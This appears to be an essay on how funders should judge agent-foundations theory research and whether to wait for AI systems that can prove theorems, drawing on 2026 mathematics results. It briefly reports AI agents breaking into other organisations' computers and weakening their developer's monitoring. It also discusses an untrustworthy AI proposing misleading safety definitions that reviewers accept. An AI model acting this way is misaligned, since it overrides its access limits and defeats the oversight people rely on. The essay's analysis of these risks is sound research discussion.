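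Whether computational mechanics counts as agent foundations depends on the definition. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* separates it from "classical Agent Foundations" and groups it with work grounded in present-day systems. It is a general theory of prediction, which is one part of reasoning, but it doesn't cover goals or decisions. A funder who counts it as a success for agent foundations should also fund similar work.

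### What a capable agent must have learned

AI researchers have long argued about whether a system needs an internal model of the world to act intelligently, or whether it can manage with learned reactions. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that in a simple kind of world, any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model. Anyone who can observe how the agent chooses can recover the model from those choices.

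Suppose an agent is about to push a sticky door 100 times and must first choose whether to aim for at most 30 openings or more than 30. A competent agent will choose the likelier goal. By changing the number 30 and seeing where the agent switches goals, an observer learns roughly how often the door opens. With enough such choices, the observer can work out the probability of every result of every action.

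The theorem puts a limit on the error. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, then

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the maximum number of stages in a goal the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If an agent is always at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best one on goals with up to 51 stages, an observer could recover a probability of 50% to within about 11 percentage points. With 201 stages, the error would be at most about 5 points. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model.

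Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model of that world. The researchers hope people will be able to extract such models from powerful AI systems and use them to check plans for danger. The models should become more accurate as the systems become more capable, but nobody has yet shown how to extract them at a realistic scale. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its world, and it does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

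The theorem's subject is agent foundations. It covers any sufficiently competent agent, however its developers built or trained it, and doesn't assume that the agent is ideally rational. But it came from an AI company's laboratory and owes little to MIRI's agenda. It shows that useful general theorems about agents are possible, and that some will appear without a grant to the small groups that specialise in them. The second finding lowers m in the formula for the hedge.

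### When separate definitions agree

In the 1930s, several mathematicians tried to define what it means to calculate something by following rules. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and Alonzo Church used a notation for functions that looks nothing like Turing's machine. Both definitions turned out to cover exactly the same calculations. This agreement is a major reason people believe the definitions capture something real, and mathematicians knew of it years before anyone could run a program.

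Agreement is therefore a useful test for theory that experiments can't yet check. Agent foundations has no comparable result about what an agent is, and Altair says he is still looking for the right definition. Some individual results do better on this test. Since at least 1950, philosophers and mathematicians had proposed properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many of them follow from their single criterion. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related theorem in 2024, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of cause and effect. The two theorems support each other, but less than they would if they had no authors in common.

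| Result | Outside experts | Use on existing AI | Experiment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Poor reviews of the papers behind it, then one excellent review | None known | None known | Many earlier proposals follow from one criterion |
| Beliefs in transformers | Praise from Kidd | Helps researchers to study small networks | Predictions came true in small networks | Little so far |
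| World models in agents | Passed review at a leading conference | None known | Worked in a 20-state simulation | A similar theorem, with two authors in common |

The result with the strongest experimental support is furthest from MIRI's original topics. Logical induction does well only on tests of theoretical quality. After ten years, this limited success should count as evidence against its practical value, but not against its truth.

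### Steam engines and Turing machines

Supporters of theory often point to history. Altair wrote that Turing worked out the theory of computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers replied that in 1936 Turing was trying to settle a problem in pure logic, and that his work on real machines came later. Altair, who had not been very confident of the claim, welcomed the correction. Turing's paper shows that theory can come before a technology, but it doesn't show that people can develop a theory in advance for a practical purpose, as agent foundations researchers are trying to do.

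Thermodynamics came after the machines it explained. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of such engines in 1824. In the discussion of Kidd's grant, Adam Scholl found it hard to imagine Carnot, Darwin or Claude Shannon relying much on quick feedback from the systems around them. Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not learned from the industry of their day. The dates fit Teixeira's argument, and Carnot's example supports studying existing neural networks, which is closer to Shai's approach than to Altair's.

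Altair also mentions the nuclear physicists who got the first reactors and bombs mostly right on the first attempt. They managed this partly because they had spent years measuring how atomic nuclei behave.

The long comment on Altair's essay makes a more general objection to these examples. People remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest, which is nearly all of it. Ten famous successes would be impressive out of 20 similar attempts, but not out of 20,000. Another participant replied that most experiments come to nothing too, and that a few successes such as relativity and information theory could make up for many failures. The critic answered that experimenters at least find out when they are wrong.

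A theorem's reputation can also exceed what it proves. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people have often taken to mean that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its surroundings as orderly as possible must respond to each situation in a fixed way. A funder in 1980 who judged the theorem by its reputation would have concluded, 45 years too early, that the question of whether control requires a model was settled.

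### Paying for research that is hard to judge

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show that starting with a small renewable grant can limit the initial loss, as intended, but do little to control later spending. In 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support, largely because of one excellent review of logical induction. It explained the decision publicly but did not name any result that would lead it to end the funding.

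A funder who keeps looking for a favourable expert will probably find one. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 10% chance of loving a worthless result, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Open Philanthropy's reviewer was unusually well qualified, and logical induction was better than the papers before it, so the praise was some evidence of progress. It would have been stronger evidence if Open Philanthropy had decided beforehand how many people to ask and how much enthusiasm would justify a larger grant.

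A funder that offers prizes doesn't have to choose among researchers, because it pays only for a solution. MIRI hoped to put $5 million into prizes. A prize needs a question clear enough that a judge will recognise the answer, and much of agent foundations is an attempt to find such questions. In April 2016, MIRI could have offered a prize for combining its two methods of reasoning about logic, but it could not have offered one for noticing that the problem had those two parts. The funder also learns little from an unclaimed prize, since the problem may be impossible or may have attracted nobody.

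Hostile review has a better record. The 2016 reviewers caught a faulty proof, and Soares's forecasts made it easier to see which verdicts were informative. He had given only a 10% chance that outsiders would like Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, so the enthusiastic review was a surprise. A funder could build on this by paying a critic to attack a theory's relevance and asking both sides to predict the outcome. Computers can increasingly check the proofs, which leaves human reviewers more time to judge relevance.

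Such reviews take a lot of time. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, the advisers and staff met for a full day, and MIRI's own people also spent considerable time. That is too much for a $200,000 grant to one theorist, but reasonable every few years for a field that costs $3 million a year.

Stopping rules need targets that suit theory. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by agent foundations researchers, describes several ways a theory can be useful without giving engineers exact numbers. It can show that something is possible, as Turing did for a machine that can run any program, or that something is impractical, as chaos theory did for forecasting the weather a month ahead. It can also describe roughly how a system will behave, which is what the researchers mostly expect from agent foundations. One suitable question from the essay is how good or bad the future is likely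 to be if an AI system pursues a slightly wrong version of human values as effectively as it can. Many researchers' fears about AI depend on the answer, and nobody has a theorem about it.

A funder could ask each group to choose a question like this, list the assumptions it considers realistic, and set a deadline. She would renew the grant if the group answered the question, showed why the question was a bad one, or made a prediction that held up in a trained network. A group at Altair's stage could get a smaller grant and an easier target, such as a definition that another group finds useful in its work.

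Any such rule will sometimes stop good research. Turing's 1936 paper would have failed a rule that demanded practical use within ten years, because the first computers to store their programs in memory did not run until 1948. But the paper would still have been in print. A funder who stops paying for theory mainly loses the people who could have taken it further, so a grant that ends should leave them enough time and money to write down what they know.

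## Should theory wait for AI systems that can do it?

A funder who finds theory hard to judge could postpone paying for it. Agent foundations research is mostly mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If she waits a year or two, she might get the same theorems from an AI system for much less money. Whether this would work depends on how much of the research consists of proving theorems, and on whether anyone could judge the rest.

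### From ten problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness on such problems was "hard to establish without expert review". By August an early version of OpenAI's Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the rates it charged for its Sol model. Astra also wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

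OpenAI began training another model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the pace surprised the company's own mathematicians.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9%. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model completely solved 63%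 of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used.

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, in every dimension. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians confirmed the next day with several proof-checking programs. Anthropic had given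 an unreleased version of Claude the same problem in August, and it failed but made progress on a related question.

These results were also cheap. The average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000. The model completely solved about 234 of 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each complete solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. The $200,000 that pays for one theorist for a year would then buy 12 to 118 solutions. A few of the hardest results took far more computing. The comparison also assumes that theorists could state their problems as clearly as OpenAI's were stated, which they usually can't in agent foundations.

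### A proof needs a statement

One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Its main theorem can be stated in only nine lines of Lean, using a definition that was already in Lean's standard library. Mathematicians had known exactly what they wanted to prove since 1859. Agent foundations researchers mostly don't know this yet. Nobody can yet formally state that an AI system pursues what its makers intend, and Alex Altair is still looking for the right definition of an agent.

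Proof-checking software doesn't help if the statement being proved is wrong. Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to check what a Lean theorem states. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is manageable in number theory because everyone agrees on the definitions, but it would be much harder in AI safety. A computer could have verified that MIRI's bonus stops the broom from interfering with its stop button, but the statement would not have covered an update that deletes the button.

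Logical induction shows which steps AI could take over. After MIRI split the problem in two, it still had to combine the two methods, and AI now seems good at combining methods. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Alpöge's proof involved a similar step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a current model might well have found the logical induction algorithm if someone had given it the criterion, but it is less clear that it would have thought of judging beliefs as if they were market prices.

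Proving and defining overlap. The key to the local smoothing proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The equation is a new concept of a sort, but the model could test it by checking whether the proof worked, and a new definition of agency has no such test.

Another October result shows that people sometimes look for definitions they don't need. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a program could decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. They were stuck because they could not find a simple enough formula to define the whole numbers among the fractions. OpenAI's model proved that no such program exists, and its proof did not need that definition. Agent foundations may contain similar shortcuts, although this one worked only because the question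 was already precise.

AI can also help people choose definitions by finding counterexamples to bad ones. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a belief about how long some logic problems must take to solve, which hundreds of papers had assumed. A theorist with a new definition of agency could ask a model to look for an absurd case that satisfies it, and might have an answer the same day. A definition that passed this test could still be wrong, but theorists would waste less time on bad definitions and get some of the quick feedback that Nora Ammann thought they lacked. This is a reason to fund theorists who work with AI now, since they can already use the tools that a patient funder would be waiting for.

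### What waiting would save

A hypothetical project illustrates the argument for waiting. Suppose it needs ten researcher-years, two to state the problem and choose definitions and eight to derive the consequences. At $200,000 a year, it costs $2 million today. If AI could do the derivations for a hundredth of the price in two years, the project would then cost $400,000 for the definitions and $16,000 for the derivations. A funder who started the whole project now would waste nearly $1.6 million.

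All of that saving comes from the derivations. If the funder also puts off the definitions, she saves nothing and finishes them two years later. Her best plan is to pay for the definitions now and put off the rest. Money is not AI safety's scarcest resource, so the more important saving may be the eight years that researchers could spend on other work.

Postponing all theory work until AI can do it makes sense only if AI will soon be good at definitions as well as proofs. It may be, since anyone who planned in August around what Claude could not prove had to revise those plans in November. One sign would be rival groups of theorists, who agree on little else, adopting a definition that a model proposed. A funder who saw this happen repeatedly would have much less reason to pay people even for conceptual work.

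A funder who waits also needs enough time between the arrival of AI that can do the research and the point when developers need the results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each possible timeline by its probability and by how much difference a strategy would make in it. Suppose people need two years to prepare a set of questions and AI then needs six months to answer them. If the gap is longer than two and a half years, a funder who waited will still finish. If it is shorter than six months, even a funder who prepared early will not. The value of starting now therefore depends on how likely the gap is to fall between six months and two and a half years.

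If AI also cut the two years of preparation to six months, a funder who waited could finish within a year. Early preparation would then matter only if the gap was between six months and a year. A moratorium like the one Kidd imagined would lengthen the gap and so make waiting safer, while the acceleration METR found at Anthropic probably shortens it.

### Unfinished theory as instructions for AI

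The main argument against waiting comes from *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir_Nesov argues that even if powerful AI is coming soon, it is worth starting research that would take people decades, because they may not have to finish it. Once AI can do alignment research, people will have to tell it what to work on, and they can only choose from the ideas that exist by then. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI system's judgement about which questions matter.

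The better people already understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI to pursue it. So it may be important to make as much partial progress as possible in the remaining years or months. Vladimir_Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Work on interpreting or controlling language models is more likely to be useful soon, so it does not need this justification. The argument also does not require a high probability that powerful AI will arrive late.

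Expecting AI to take over the work changes what counts as a good result. A theorist who might otherwise spend a year on a difficult lemma should instead spend it explaining which lemmas would matter and why. One commenter, Kabir Kumar, thought a more accurate title would have said that the value of such research lies in prompting future AIs.

David Manheim, who had earlier defended spending on foundational research, strongly agreed with the post. He added in support that superintelligence could still be a long way off after the first roughly human-level systems arrive, and that aligning those systems would not necessarily make their successors safe. He thought people were treating their most likely scenario as if it were certain, and so undervalued research that would matter greatly in other scenarios.

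Another commenter compared the situation to research on ageing, where people now collect data that AI might use later. The comparison overstates the harm of delaying theory, because nobody can go back and collect twenty years of medical records, while a good enough AI system could supply a missing definition later. The case for agent foundations depends on people being better than AI at choosing research directions, or at least more trustworthy, when AI systems take over the research.

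### Who would give AI the work?

In the same discussion, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to assign AI agents to work on a theory. If company leaders do not respect a line of research, they are unlikely to give it any of their AI workforce, so the human preparation will probably have been wasted. Jurkovic therefore thought researchers should put much of their effort into credibility and into a widely accepted account of how their theory would help. They should also prepare to supervise AI agents, since companies might want human experts to manage large numbers of them for a while, and would be less likely to hire people without recognisable credentials or good industry relations.

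John Wentworth, the theorist who hopes for something like a statistical mechanics of agents, thought this overstated the importance of company leaders. He argued that no company keeps its best technology private for long, and that if even one leading company sells access to its models, researchers elsewhere can use them on whatever they like. He thought theorists should learn how to get useful research out of AI instead of trying to win over executives.

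Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS replied that companies with AI good enough to speed up their own research would keep more of their computing power for themselves. Outsiders might make progress but still finish too late, because safety research has to be done before somebody builds a dangerous system. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all. Thane Ruthenis worried more about access, because companies might withdraw their best models from the public if the models were too useful for cyberattacks, or offer them only to large, wealthy customers. If progress was also accelerating, a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with far weaker systems.

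The events of 2026 support both sides. Teixeira and Ruthenis were right that the strongest systems would appear inside companies first. OpenAI had not released the model behind the October papers when it published them, and Alpöge works for Anthropic. But OpenAI used an internal version of Astra for its ten results in August and had released Astra to the public by early October. Wentworth's doubts about computing power also look reasonable, at least for clearly stated problems, since almost any theorist could afford three hours of ChatGPT Pro. For now, agent foundations researchers do not need a company's permission to try AI on their problems. They would still need developers to adopt the results, and the credibility that Jurkovic recommends would help with that too.

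### A tenfold discount

Charbel-Raphaël made the most detailed objection in the discussion, guessing that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. An AI system doing research would probably do better starting from a half-finished decision theory paper than from nothing. But if only months or a few years remain, writing that paper takes time away from policy work and from monitoring current systems. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists like an argument that keeps their work relevant.

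The factor of ten is a guess with no calculation behind it. If it is right, a programme that would otherwise have reduced the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would reduce it by 0.01. That could still be worth funding if the programme was cheap enough. Charbel-Raphaël and Vladimir_Nesov agree that unfinished theory has some value. They disagree about whether another hour spent on it is worth more than an hour spent on something else, and the post gives no argument that it is.

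Unfinished theory could also do harm by misdirecting AI systems that build on it. If real AI systems rarely need formal proof, as one of Open Philanthropy's advisers expected, a thousand AI agents starting from MIRI's papers on Vingean reflection might produce a huge number of correct but useless theorems. Charbel-Raphaël suggested giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps mainly about research methods and how to verify results.

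A funder could reduce this danger by asking each group to write down the strongest objections to its approach as well as the approach itself. People could then give some AI agents several rival agendas along with the objections, and let other agents start with no agenda. If the agents without an agenda made better progress, people would learn that the human preparation had been a hindrance while they could still change course.

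### Judging the work of an AI that nobody trusts

Other commenters thought the plan depended on an AI system that nobody should trust. One, who writes as Haiku, argued that the systems people want as research assistants are misaligned, that safety research is far behind and unlikely to catch up, and that governance is a better bet. Kumar thought the argument assumed that AI capable of such research would have few goals of its own. A commenter called TAG replied in April 2025 that AI at the time did have few goals of its own. That reply is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' computers and weakened the company's own monitoring.

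Lean protects people against false proofs. An untrustworthy AI system would find it hard to get one past several independent checkers, however persuasive its explanation. It could more easily choose a definition of "safe" that left out the dangerous cases, or argue that a sound theorem applied to a system when it did not. No program checks those steps, and people may struggle to follow them. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. That length does not matter much, because people understand the statement and a computer has checked the proof. With no program to check it, a 250,000-page argument that a definition captures human intentions would be worthless to anyone who had to rely on it.

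AI is therefore most useful to theorists on problems with a short statement that people can understand and a long proof that a computer can check. A commenter called Mis-Understandings similarly concluded that if AI systems that can do research are coming soon, people mainly need a way to verify an approach before handing it over, and evidence about whether it could work at all. The commenter warned that people should keep some research for themselves, such as work on hiding things from AI or on questions where it is hard to judge whether an answer was given in good faith.

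The quality of the reviewers could matter as much as the quality of the AI. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 definitions, of which 5 are good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They end up with about 4.5 good definitions and 19 bad ones, so fewer than one in five accepted definitions is good. If better training helps reviewers cut the share of bad definitions they accept to 5%, almost half of the accepted definitions will be good. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the AI system is not trying to fool anyone. If it is, it will propose the bad definitions that reviewers are most likely to accept.

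Mathematicians already need people to do this kind of work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI described the October papers as "The beginning, not the completion". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand them. For work on the exponential time hypothesis, OpenAI could turn to two of the people who had proposed it. But agent foundations has perhaps fifteen full-time researchers, so even fifty AI-written papers on agency would keep all of them busy for a long time.

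### What to do now and what to leave

| Task | When to do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State open problems precisely | Now | AI can work on them as soon as someone has stated them |
| Decide what a good answer must do | Now | People can set the standard before an AI system tries to persuade them |
| Attack existing definitions | Now, with AI | Counterexamples are already cheap |
| Record failed approaches | Now | Much of this knowledge is only in researchers' heads |
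| Train people to judge theory | Now | It takes years |
| Derive long results from settled definitions | Later | AI will probably do it faster and for much less |
| Turn finished arguments into Lean | Later | Models already do this for difficult proofs |
| Run experiments that need a lot of engineering | Later | Jurkovic expects AI to make engineering cheap |

Logical induction again shows why people should agree on standards before anyone proposes a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues could check their criterion against properties that other people had proposed long before, so nobody had chosen those properties to make it look good. A similar list of properties for definitions of agency, or for a system that accepts correction, would be useful whether a person or a machine eventually made the proposal.

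It is hard to leave derivations to AI and definitions to people, because theorists often discover that a definition is wrong only when they try to prove something with it. Students also learn to judge proofs by writing them, so a field that left every derivation to AI might have no competent judges after a few years. So funders should still pay for some derivations, mainly short ones that test a new definition or train a newcomer. They should be much more reluctant to pay for a three-year project to extend a theory whose definitions nobody disputes.

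A funder could also test fairly cheaply how much agent foundations research AI can already do. Some problems in the field are precise enough to give to a model, such as finding better bounds on how long logical induction takes to reach good beliefs. Vanessa Kosoy's search for a practical replacement for Solomonoff's predictor may be close to precise enough. Trying twenty such problems at $1,000 an attempt would cost $20,000, a tenth of the annual cost of one theorist. If public models solved several, theorists could stop working on problems of that kind and concentrate on finding new ones. If theorists could not come up with twenty problems that were clear enough, the funder should pay them to write some before paying anyone for a proof.
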